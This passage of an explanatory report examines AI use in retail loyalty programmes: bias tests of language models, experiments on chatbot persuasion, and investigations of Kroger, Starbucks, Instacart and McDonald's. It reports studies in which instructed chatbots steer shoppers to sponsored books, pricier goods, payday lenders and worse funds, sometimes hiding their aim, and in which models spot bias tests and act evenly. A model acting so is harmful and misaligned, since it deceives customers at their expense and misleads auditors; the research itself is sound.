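| Agarwal and colleagues, rejections by Qwen2.5-7B | Be fair and obey lending law | 4.1 points | 6.8 points |

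The instruction to use no bias also removed the racial gap in approvals. The mortgage results for small models may depend partly on an unusual prompt format, which could have weakened the instructions. Still, a retailer can't assume that an instruction will work for other models and traits because it worked for one. Instructions can also create discrimination. GPT-4o showed no gender gap in pay until Cohen and colleagues firmly told it to charge more for one sex. It then set rates about 20% higher for whichever sex they named.

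Another approach is to remove signs of education and social class from the customer's text before the model decides. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite complaints in one neutral style, which cut that model's education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%. For another model, the same rewriting reversed two gaps instead of removing them. The rewriting did not clearly make either model's individual decisions more consistent.

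### How the design of a test changes its result

Some earlier tests of language models found a bias against minorities, while others found a bias in their favour. Lukk showed that the form of the question could explain part of this disagreement. When the 14 models he tested rated requests one at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When the models ranked requests side by side, Black claimants did no better or worse than White claimants, and Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places lower. These effects are small, but a researcher who used only one format could have reported a bias in the opposite direction from a researcher who used only the other.

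Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, using names to signal race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the margin of error is too wide to show that list position matters more.

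The researchers also found an error in one of their own checks. They had attached the Black and White names to different applications, which made a change in the wording of the instructions appear to shift the ratings against Black applicants by 0.32 points. The difference shrank to 0.01 once they corrected for this.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In Lukk's experiment, the typical model always divided the money equally when the claimants differed only in race, but did so in only 2% of cases when their situations differed too. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of this increase may be due to chance, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, and unequal amounts produce some gap even without bias.

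Vohra and Ravikiran found that models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so equal treatment in such tests is not specific to race. When asked what the requests were for, the models usually identified both the race and hobby comparisons as tests of bias. A test that compares nearly identical customers may therefore reveal little about how a model treats the varied customers of a real shop.

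Random variation can also look like discrimination. Some researchers compare the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the difference between two runs of the same request. With six groups, the gap is on average about 2.25 times the difference between runs even if the model treats everyone alike, because the highest and lowest of six scores usually differ more than two scores picked at random. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they took a ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias.

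Names are an imperfect signal of race because they can also suggest social class. Testers may get different results from the same model depending on whether they signal a customer's demographic group through a name, a dialect or an explicit statement, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates. Testers also cannot rely on a model's explanation of its choices. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), seven language models slightly favoured doctors whose names suggested women or minorities, but never mentioned this in their explanations.

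### A test for a loyalty programme

A convincing test would use the retailer's whole system, including the software that divides the budget, because a fair prediction can still lead to unfair offers. The tester would copy the records of several thousand real members who had agreed to take part and change one detail in each copy. The tester would then mix the copies into ordinary batches of members in random order, to make the test harder for a model to recognise and to prevent list position from distorting the result.

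In one set of copies of a member's record, the tester would change only the name or the recorded race, sex or age. In another, the tester would change a possible proxy, such as the postcode. In a third, the tester would replace a few purchases that hint at a group with others of the same price and type, such as a shampoo for a different kind of hair, because a model can infer race from purchases without seeing a name. Total spending, frequency of visits and past use of coupons would stay the same. For each pair, the tester would record the value of the discount, the final price and whether the member received any offer.

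The test itself also needs checking. Running unchanged records twice would show how much offers vary by chance, and changing an irrelevant detail would show how offers shift when any detail is edited. The tester could also reduce one group's discounts by 10 cents to confirm that the test detects the difference. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of about a dollar, detecting an average gap of 5 cents with 80% probability would take about 3,100 pairs.

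In the example of the rival store, paired tests would show that the address decides who gets the coupon, but they would not reveal the gap between 1.60 and 0.60 dollars. To find that gap, the tester would have to compare the offers that real members of each group received, using traits the members had reported themselves. Comparing members who cost the same to serve would match Strack and Yang's definition of equal prices.

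If changing only a customer's recorded race changed the discount, that would be direct discrimination. If only changing the address changed the discount, the address would explain the gap between groups, but the retailer and its critics could still disagree about whether competition from a nearby store justifies the gap.

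## Experiments on manipulation and steering

A loyalty programme could treat every group of members alike and still take advantage of all of them. It can influence members in three main ways. The structure of a reward can make them buy sooner or spend more, the wording of a message can change which product they choose, and a conversation can reveal how much they are willing to pay.

Most experiments on manipulation and steering measure whether people's behaviour changed, which is evidence of influence. To show harm, researchers also need to measure what would have been better for the buyer, such as the same product at a lower price. To show manipulation, they need evidence that the influence bypassed or exploited people's judgement.

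### Rewards that seem close

People tend to work harder as they approach a reward, which psychologists call the goal-gradient effect. Clark Hull described it in the 1930s after observing that rats ran faster as they neared food. In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*, Ran Kivetz, Oleg Urminsky and Yuhuang Zheng (2006) found the same pattern at a campus café that gave customers a free coffee after ten purchases. The time between purchases shrank by about 20%, or 0.7 days, between the start and end of the card. A growing coffee habit does not explain this, because customers slowed down again when they started a new card.

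The effect also occurs when the reward only seems closer. Kivetz and colleagues gave some customers a card with ten empty spaces and others a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, but those with the head start took 12.7 days on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. *The Endowed Progress Effect* (Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze, 2006) reports a similar test with 300 car wash customers. Everyone needed eight washes to earn a free one, but 34% of customers given a ten-space card with two free stamps finished it, compared with 19% of those given an eight-space card.

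Neither experiment measured whether customers ended up worse off. Someone who buys a tenth coffee on Thursday instead of Friday pays the usual price and gets the free one a day earlier. The two free stamps come nearer to manipulation, because they only make the reward look closer.

Tesco, the largest supermarket chain in the UK, gives members of its Clubcard programme personal spending targets, called Clubcard Challenges, and awards points for reaching them. The Grocer, a British trade magazine, calls the challenges "gamified and personalised" and reports that Tesco worked on them with the software company Eagle Eye. Sarah Jarvis, a director at Eagle Eye, told the magazine that retailers gain most from "stretch" offers, which try to get a shopper to come back sooner, buy a premium alternative or start buying a new type of product. She said the goal of such offers in general is to change shoppers'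 behaviour.

Suppose a member usually spends 100 pounds a month. A target of 90 pounds would reward them for their usual spending, so a retailer with their purchase record might set the target at 120 pounds and offer 3 pounds in points for reaching it. If the member reaches it by stocking up on things they would have bought next month, they gain 3 pounds. If they instead buy 20 pounds' worth of extra food that they value at only 12 pounds, they lose 5 pounds after counting the points.

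The retailer could use the goal-gradient effect by sending a reminder when the member is 5 pounds short. It could also imitate the free stamps by raising the target to 140 pounds and crediting the member with 20 at the start. Setting every target just above the member's usual spending would also create a loyalty penalty, since someone who usually spends 200 pounds would have to spend more than that to earn the same 3 pounds.

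Tesco personalises its targets, and the café and car wash experiments show that the apparent distance to a reward can change how people buy. There appears to be no public evidence that Tesco sets or times its challenges to exploit this effect, or that members buy things they do not want to complete them. It is also unclear whether a language model helps choose the targets. That may change, because Tesco has signed a three-year deal with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, partly to overhaul its personalised Clubcard offers.

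### What people notice in a chatbot's replies

A chatbot can change its approach from one reply to the next, unlike a stamp card, which has its rules printed on it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied whether people recognise manipulative patterns in chatbot replies. They identified eleven patterns from earlier research and reported incidents, and wrote a scenario for each. For every scenario, 34 participants compared a reply that used the pattern with a neutral one.

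Participants readily noticed replies that claimed false authority, sounded overconfident, intruded on their privacy or seemed to serve a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which resemble a chatbot's usual style. They were especially likely to miss these when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most resisted the patterns they considered deceptive, but a few accepted or preferred some of them because they found the replies comforting, convenient or entertaining.

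Shoppers comparing products are concentrating on a task, so they may well miss a shopping assistant's flattery. They would also see one reply at a time, with no neutral version for comparison. However, Shi and colleagues studied perceptions, so their results do not show that any of the patterns changed people's decisions.

### One conversation or eight weeks

Other researchers have measured decisions outside shopping. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared a language model with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a 1-pound bonus to the charity. On average, participants who talked to the model gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser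 gave about 7 pence more.

In related experiments on political opinions, the model's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up. A shopping assistant that gives customers a long list of claims about a product might therefore persuade them whether or not the claims are true.

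The donation test shows only influence, because giving a few more pence to a children's charity is not obviously harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the effect when they offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later. Such fading offers little protection to shoppers, who have usually paid by then.

An experiment with covert persuasion found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Another group had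 a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved support by 21 points.

Covert persuasion had a smaller effect partly because many people never encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. On a broader measure of opinion, the average effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation. If the covert effect came entirely from the 60% who encountered the subject, it was about 0.057 for them, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

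The eight-week experiment is better evidence about a general chatbot that slips a sponsor's brand into conversations on other subjects than about a retailer's shopping assistant. A shopping assistant has many more opportunities to promote a brand, because customers come to it to talk about what to buy.

### Shopping assistants that favour the seller

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a shopping assistant on 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Afterwards, they scored how well participants could identify the sponsored books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

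| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

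Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. With those instructions, it praised the sponsored books and gave the others short, flat descriptions or added caveats about them. Conversations in which the chatbot disparaged the alternatives more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, although the researchers did not vary this tactic experimentally. Labelling the sponsored books left the persuasive text unchanged, and the drop in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

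To see whether people valued the books they had been steered to, Salvi and colleagues let them swap their choice for 1 dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. This is weak evidence that steering did no harm. A reader who would otherwise have found a book worth 6 dollars to them, but was talked into one worth 2, would keep either book rather than take the dollar, so the test could not detect that loss.

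The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1 point in the search group. So roughly a seventh of those who had kept a book after persuasion changed their minds after learning how the chatbot had promoted it.

Zac and Gal describe an experiment with clearer financial stakes in an article for the website ProMarket. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. The increase was largest, averaging more than 1 euro, among those who used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer shoppers towards more expensive products. This version asked one shopper looking for a black T-shirt whether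 they wanted something "a little more premium".

The more expensive clothes had no better customer ratings, so the shoppers seem to have paid more without getting better quality. But ratings are only a rough guide to quality, and some shoppers may have liked the brand they bought. Spending also rose with the standard versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so a shopping assistant can raise spending without being instructed to. Zac and Gal attribute this rise partly to the chatbots' habit of recommending well-known brands, whereas Amazon's own search favours bestsellers.

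*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which a travel assistant has a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. The assistant could recommend a sponsored flight for 1,200 to 1,500 dollars or another on a comparable schedule for 500 to 700 dollars. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. A passenger who followed that advice would pay at least 500 dollars more, but the experiment had no human passengers.

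When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. The request may have worked, where the bookshop's labels had not, because it changed what the model wrote. Asking for a table would not protect people who do not suspect a problem. Maier and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high interest, and then had a user describe money troubles. The ten open models promoted the lenders in 95.8% of their replies.

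### Steering with a question

An assistant can also steer customers by choosing what to ask them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows this with two pairs of headphones and two simulated customers, whose opposite priorities mean that a different pair suits each. When the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, both truthfully answer "comfort", and a program then picks the same pair for both. The question leaves out the feature that one customer cares about most, so the answers cannot show which pair suits which customer.

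In 40 simulated cases, Li compared neutral questions with slanted ones that asked about the sponsored product's main advantage and deliberately left out its rival's. One model asked the question, and a separate model that did not know which product was sponsored made the recommendation. The slanted questions raised the sponsored product's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%. They left the simulated customer with a less suitable product in 12 cases and a more suitable one in none. Another model checked 20 of the conversations and judged every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer, so an auditor who looked only for false statements or illogical advice would have found nothing wrong.

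This happened only when the model was explicitly told to ask one-sided questions. When Li told it only that the platform would benefit from selling one of the products, the model asked about both products' strengths in 39 of 40 cases and no recommendation changed. Li invented the customers' preferences, so the experiment shows that the method can work in principle but not how often it would leave real shoppers worse off.

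### A choice with a wrong answer

It is hard to prove that a shopper chose the wrong book or T-shirt, because tastes differ. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two investment funds, one of which was certain to pay less. The funds followed the same index and differed only in their fees. One charged more for each purchase, and the other took a larger percentage at the end.

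Suppose an investor pays in 100 dollars each month. Fund A takes 1 dollar from each payment and 3% of the final value, while Fund B takes 3 dollars and 2%. With A, the investor keeps 97% of what 99 dollars a month grows to, which is the same as investing 96.03 dollars a month without fees. With B, the investor keeps 98% of what 97 dollars a month grows to, equivalent to investing 95.06 dollars. A pays out about 1% more whether the market rises or falls, but B's lower percentage could make it look like the better deal.

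Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund, according to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026). With a chatbot that promoted the better fund, 87% did, and with one that promoted the worse fund, 34% did. Participants earned more if they invested better, so the chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced some participants' earnings.

In one version, telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their decision made no significant difference. The bank's chatbot was also more effective than human advisers who earned a commission and had no financial training. When both promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing correctly was 13.6 percentage points lower with the chatbot than with the advisers.

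This is the clearest evidence that a chatbot's advice can harm the people who follow it. But it comes from finance rather than retail, and the task was hard enough that a third of people chose wrongly without help. Shoppers may be harder to mislead about familiar groceries than about fees they rarely compare.

### What a conversation reveals

In conversations of at most four turns with a seller, the headphone shoppers simulated by Alavi and Nozari revealed roughly how much they would pay. Alavi and Nozari argue that telling a shopping model to be discreet would not solve the problem, because the model reveals the customer's spending limit by imitating the customer well. For example, a model shopping for someone on a tight budget hesitates over a 40-dollar difference, and a model shopping for a music enthusiast asks about sound quality.

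The researchers suggest other protections, such as hiding customers behind an intermediary, rotating the customer descriptions that the model receives, or pooling several customers' requests. Each would make the shopping assistant less personal.

A retailer that runs its own assistant could learn about customers directly from their conversations with it. The Grocer reports that the data used for personalised offers are starting to include what customers tell chatbots, such as their health goals, allergies and ethical views. Customers who mention a nut allergy want the assistant to help them find safe food. They may not expect this information to affect their discounts, and The Grocer does not report that it does.

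Knowing a customer's limit harms the customer only if the seller uses it, and models without special training have been poor at doing so. In *PrefBench*, models sold packages of optional extras for a car to 7,500 simulated buyers. The models were given each buyer's age group, income group and household type, and had up to five rounds to agree a price. They closed more than 99% of the deals, but the best model made an average profit of only 6,749 dollars, compared with 6,572 for random offers and 14,774 for a simple rule for making concessions. The models priced too low, which benefited the simulated buyers.

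Other models have bargained better. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models of 2025, using real product listings and invented price limits, and measured each side's share of the available gain. If a seller would accept 60 dollars and a buyer would pay 100, the gain is 40 dollars, and a price of 90 gives the seller 75% of it. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded gradually, and it also completed the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did worst.

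Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models to bargain. Training on examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer agreements. A further stage, which rewarded good results, restored the number of agreements but reversed some of the increase in their share. The models did not learn from this reward to tell a sensible refusal from a bad deal. A retailer can therefore train a model to bargain better, but has to check what the training rewards.

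This kind of bargaining amounts to personalised pricing, because customers who resist longer pay less for the same item. It need not involve deception, but the standard instructions in these negotiations included "pressure tactics", and the results do not separate their effect from that of ordinary haggling. Since both sides were language models, the experiment also cannot show how much a human customer would concede.

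### From influence to harm

In some of these experiments, people made real choices involving money or goods, or choices they believed were real. Those experiments differ in how well they measured whether participants lost anything.

| Experiment | Change in behaviour | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Kivetz and colleagues | Bought coffee sooner | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Gave 21 pence more to charity | Not measured |
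| Salvi and colleagues | Sponsored choices rose from 22% to 61% | Kept the book about as often |
| Zac and Gal | Spent over 1 euro more | No better-rated product |
| Greubel and colleagues | Correct choices fell from 64% to 34% | Lower return in any market |

Harm and manipulation do not always occur together. The bookshop chatbot that hid its aim was manipulative even if its customers enjoyed their books, because it presented a sales pitch as impartial advice. The investment chatbot harmed people even when they knew the bank had an interest in their choice. It mostly used the same kinds of argument as the human advisers, such as pointing to the fees, so it may have misled people by emphasising one true fact over another.

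Loyalty programmes also offer choices in which one option is clearly worse. For example, a member who can use only one coupon on a 30-dollar purchase should choose 5 dollars off over 15% off, which saves 4.50 dollars. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a retailer's assistant could persuade members to use the worse coupon.

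## Investigations of working loyalty programmes and shopping apps

Experiments can show what a shopping system could do to customers, but not what companies actually do, so journalists and consumer groups have examined programmes that millions of people use. They can't inspect the software, so they rely on records that privacy laws require companies to release, prices on volunteers' screens and figures that executives give investors. Four cases from 2025, at Kroger, Starbucks, Instacart and McDonald's, have drawn wide attention. Nobody has shown that a language model played a part in any of them.

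### Kroger's file on an occasional shopper

Hazem Salem, a member of Kroger's free loyalty programme, used Oregon's privacy law to request the data that the company held about him. He received a 62-page file, and most of what Kroger had inferred about him was wrong. The file is the main evidence in *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles*, an investigation that the US consumer group Consumer Reports published in May 2025.

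| | Kroger's profile | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female | Male |
| Household | 2 people | 3 people |
| Education | High school | College degree |
| Income | About $66,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Travel | More likely abroad than in the US | Mostly in the US |

Kroger also scored Salem out of 7 for various interests. It gave him 6 for going on a cruise, which he does not want to do. It gave him 4 for a cat and 4 for a dog, which Consumer Reports also counts as an error because the family has no pets. But if the scale runs from 1 to 7, a 4 is the midpoint and may only mean that Kroger did not know.

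One file cannot show how often Kroger makes such mistakes. Salem buys most of his food at a cheaper chain and goes to his local Kroger-owned shop only for a few special brands, so the company had little data about him. It may know its regular customers much better.

Kroger classed Salem, a member of its loyalty programme, as "non-loyal", and Consumer Reports concluded that he was therefore likely to get fewer of Kroger's best discounts. The reporters inferred this without comparing his coupons with another member's, and he might get more instead. Salem lives a few blocks from the shop but spends most of his grocery money elsewhere, so a good coupon might change his behaviour more than a regular customer's. A retailer that rewards past spending would send him fewer discounts, but one that targets the customers whose spending a discount would increase most might send him more.

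Kroger personalises discounts, but told Consumer Reports that it "does not personalize prices on its products". The company said it bases the discounts mainly on members' past purchases and interactions with Kroger, and that it may also use demographic or online data to choose who sees an offer. It would not disclose what makes a customer "loyal" or how many members qualify.

Some later coverage overstated the case. ConsumerAffairs' *Kroger uses 'income predictor' to shape pricing, investigation finds* reported that the income estimate helps determine how loyal Kroger considers a shopper, and that people with lower predicted incomes could get fewer or less valuable discounts. The original article claims only that the errors about income and education "might play a role" in how Kroger treats Salem. Kroger rejected the whole investigation in a statement quoted in The Record's *Consumer Reports: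 Kroger using loyalty program to package, sell customer data*, calling the allegations misinformation based on "a handful of discrete issues from billions of daily transactions".

Kroger lets customers ask it to correct their files, which makes a better test possible, though nobody appears to have tried it. Researchers could recruit several hundred members whose files understate their income and have a random half correct the figure at once while the others wait. If the first half's coupons then changed more than the second half's, that would show that the income estimate affects discounts.

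Kroger also has reasons besides coupons to profile its customers. It acknowledged to Salem that his data may have gone to more than 50 companies, including a large data broker and two tobacco companies. Kroger says it sells the tobacco companies only limited sales data. According to Consumer Reports, more than 35% of Kroger's net income comes from its "alternative profit" business, which includes marketing based on shoppers' data.

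Kroger's in-house data unit, 84.51°, analyses shoppers' records and creates the personalised discounts. Income estimates and scores out of 7 are typical of ordinary statistical software, and Consumer Reports presents no evidence that a language model produced them.

### Starbucks and the customer who bought more

In October 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, used California's privacy law to get his file from Starbucks. According to passages quoted in First Insight's *Retailers Under Fire For Covert “Surveillance Pricing”*, the eight-page file listed every drink and snack he had bought since 2022, every offer he had received and every tap he had made in the app. *Got a store rewards card?* (Leon, 2025) covers a radio interview in which Fowler said he had tapped more than 90 times in one day.

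The file covered both purchases and offers, so Fowler could compare them over time. According to the trade publication Retail Dive, he noticed that the app had shown him fewer promotions in the months when he bought more coffee.

Starbucks would have a motive to show heavy buyers fewer deals, since a discount costs it money if the customer would have bought the coffee anyway. The company confirmed that it uses "inferences" from purchase history to decide who gets discounts, according to the personal finance site Moneywise. In 2024, it told investors that its AI tool, Deep Brew, helps it to "identify and incentivize specific Rewards members cohorts". But Starbucks denied setting individual prices. In ConsumerAffairs' *Starbucks rewards may be costing loyal customers more*, a spokesperson said that the programme encourages frequent visits and does not penalise anyone for how much they spend.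 The company did not make clear whether it deliberately shows heavy buyers fewer deals.

Starbucks also said that it had cut the number of offers to all members, which could explain Fowler's pattern on its own. If it sent every member ten offers a month in 2023 and five in 2025, a member who went from eight coffees a month to sixteen over that period would have received fewer offers while buying more coffee, even though Starbucks treated everyone alike. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare different members in the same month. The general cut would explain the pattern if occasional buyers also got five offers a month in 2025, but not if they still got ten.

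If one person's file shows fewer offers in the months when they bought more, that does not show that frequent customers get fewer offers than infrequent ones. Suppose Starbucks sends an offer to anyone who has not bought a coffee for two weeks. A customer who buys coffee in bursts would get offers in the quiet months and none in the busy ones. Over a whole year, though, this customer might receive more offers than someone who buys less coffee but never goes two weeks without one.

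The comparison also depends on which rewards it includes. The column that First Insight reposted describes a "reverse loyalty program" in which Fowler paid more the more he bought, but members also earn points on their purchases. If the points from each coffee are worth 25 cents and each coupon is worth a dollar, a member who buys 10 coffees and gets four coupons receives $6.50 in rewards, or 65 cents per coffee. One who buys 20 coffees and gets two coupons receives $7, or 35 cents per coffee. The heavier buyer gets more rewards in total but pays more per coffee, so Starbucks and its critics could both describe the result accurately.

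Samuel Levine, a co-author of *The Loyalty Trap*, said only that Fowler's report "suggests" that the most loyal customers were getting the fewest coupons. Several hundred Californians could test this by pooling their files. Even a clear gap would not prove that Starbucks meant to penalise loyalty, since uplift targeting can have that effect without anyone intending it.

News coverage of the case calls Deep Brew an AI tool but does not identify it as a language model. A company can choose which groups of members to send offers to without a language model.

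### Instacart's different prices for the same basket

Investigators also can't tell from a single file whether two people see different prices at the same moment. They need many shoppers to check prices at once. Groundwork Collaborative, a US economic think tank, organised such a study with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation, and published the results in December 2025.

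The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, each using a different Safeway or Target shop. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, opened Instacart, selected the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They sent in screenshots of the prices but bought nothing. The fifth test took place in a conference room in Washington, D.C., so that all participants were in the same location, and it produced the same kind of result. In total, 437 people submitted data. Many had chosen the wrong size of a product or missed an item, so the analysis covers only 193 of them.

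Instacart showed 74% of the items at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23%. The cost of the whole basket varied by about 7%. In Seattle, the same groceries came to $114.34 for some people and $119.85 or $123.93 for others. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

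The researchers estimate that these differences could cost a family of four about 1,200 dollars a year, or 7% of the 17,424 dollars that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. The 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive basket at each shop, so a family would lose that much only if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. Instacart said its tests were short and that it assigned customers to them at random by product category and location. If so, most families would pay more for some items and less for others. One participant with the lowest total in a test still saw the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

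It is also unclear what shoppers would have paid without the tests. The table shows how the prices of two items varied.

| Item and shop | Price | Share of shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Crackers, Safeway in Seattle | $3.99 | 8% |
| | $4.31 | 8% |
| | $4.69 | 22% |
| | $4.89 | 62% |
| Pasta, Target in North Canton, Ohio | $1.19 | 24% |
| | $1.39 | About 63% |
| | $1.43 | 13% |

Instacart told the researchers that most customers see "the standard price". If the most common price in the table is the standard one, nobody paid extra for the crackers and 38% of shoppers got them for less. For the pasta, 24% paid less than the standard price and 13% paid 4 cents more. But not every item had one price that was so clearly the most common, and Instacart did not publish its standard prices.

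The study shows that people saw different prices, but not that Instacart based those prices on personal data. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. Sorting people by income could produce such groups, but so could sorting them at random. The researchers looked for links between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant.

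That result is evidence against large price gaps between demographic groups, but it does not rule out personalised prices. With 193 people spread over five shops, the study could easily have missed a gap of 1%. In the Safeway tests, the researchers did not ask volunteers about their past use of Instacart, and some may have opened an account just for the study, which would have left the software with no purchase history to use. A stronger test would compare accounts with contrasting purchase histories over many baskets.

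Instacart had advertised tools that could do more than random tests. According to company pages cited by Groundwork Collaborative, retailers and brands can target offers based on whether a customer is new and how close they are to a competing shop. When Instacart bought the pricing software company Eversight in 2022, it listed age, household income and purchase history among the data it could use. These pages describe what the software can do, and Instacart said its price tests used no personal or demographic data, but it also said that food brands advertising on its site "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts.

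The screenshots also showed a practice closer to manipulation than to price discrimination. Everyone in the Seattle test saw saltine crackers on sale for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93 for some people and $5.99 or $6.69 for others. The same sale price therefore looked like a 33% discount to some shoppers and a 40% discount to others. Groundwork Collaborative could not determine why the original prices differed.

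Instacart said only ten retailers, all of which already charged more on Instacart than in their shops, had taken part in the price tests. Target said it had no business relationship with the company and did not tell Instacart what to charge. Instacart then acknowledged that it copies Target's public prices and adds an amount to cover its costs, and that it had been testing how much to add.

On 22 December, less than two weeks after the study came out, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests. Carroll reports in *Instacart’s controversial pricing experiment is now off the menu* that the company promised two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same shop would see the same prices. The promise does not cover discounts. Instacart will still let retailers and brands test different promotions on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart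 Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. These discounts may depend on personal data, which Instacart says its item price tests did not use.

Instacart describes Eversight's software as AI, but there is no evidence that the price tests used a language model. Comparing sales between random groups of shoppers who see different prices takes only ordinary statistics.

### McDonald's visits before and after joining

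*The Loyalty Trap* reports that McDonald's customers averaged 10.5 visits in the year before joining its loyalty programme and 26 in the year after. The figures come from an August 2025 call with investors, in which the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, gave them as US averages for "the same customer" (McDonald's, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Following the same people is better than comparing members with non-members, because keen customers are more likely to join. The trade publication CX Dive (2025) instead reported 10.5 visits as the average for customers outside the programme.

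Even Kempczinski's version cannot separate the programme's effect from changes in habit already under way. Someone who starts a job next to a McDonald's might go there twice as often as before even without the app, and might install it in the first week because they now buy lunch regularly. To rule this out, McDonald's would need to know how often similar people who did not join visited.

The way McDonald's counted visits may also have changed. Members identify themselves when they scan the app, but Kempczinski did not explain how the company counted visits by people who had not yet joined. If it recognised them by their payment cards, it would have missed every visit when they paid in cash. If it missed half of a customer's earlier visits, someone who really went from 21 visits a year to 26 would appear to have gone from 10.5 to 26. And if McDonald's left out people who joined for one free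 item and never came back, the average for the second year would be too high.

McDonald's could measure how joining affects visits by offering a free meal for joining to a randomly chosen half of a large group of non-members. Suppose 30% of that half joined, compared with 10% of the other half, so the offer led 20% of the first half to join. If the first half then averaged one more visit a year than the other half, not counting the free meal, that would be about five extra visits a year for each person who joined because of the offer.

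McDonald's and its critics both treat the rise as an effect of the programme. CX Dive reports that Kempczinski told investors that getting more customers to join is "how we're going to drive this business". In KQED's *How Loyalty Programs Manipulate Consumers and Steal Personal Data*, Levine used the same figures as evidence that companies are "cracking the code" of which games, notifications and rewards bring people in. A large effect would suit both the company, which wants investors to value its programme, and critics who want regulators to worry about it. Even if the programme caused the whole rise, the extra visits could have been for cheaper meals that members were glad to have, or for meals they would have been better off without.

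Reece Rogers, a *Wired* journalist and member of the McDonald's loyalty programme, requested his data from the company and received 515 pages. *McDonald’s tracks customer with 515-page ‘Minority Report’-style dossier to gauge spending habits* (Zilber, 2026) reports that the company expected Rogers to visit 2.16 times in the next six weeks and spend 13.49 dollars per order, or 29.15 dollars in total. The company put his "Customer Attrition Likelihood", the chance that he would stop coming, at zero. McDonald's replied that it uses past purchases to deliver "the most relevant deals, offers and messages".

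An uplift model would save money on a member who is certain to return. The file does not prove that McDonald's uses the prediction this way, but it lists the offers the company sent Rogers, so he could make the same comparison as Fowler, with the same limits.

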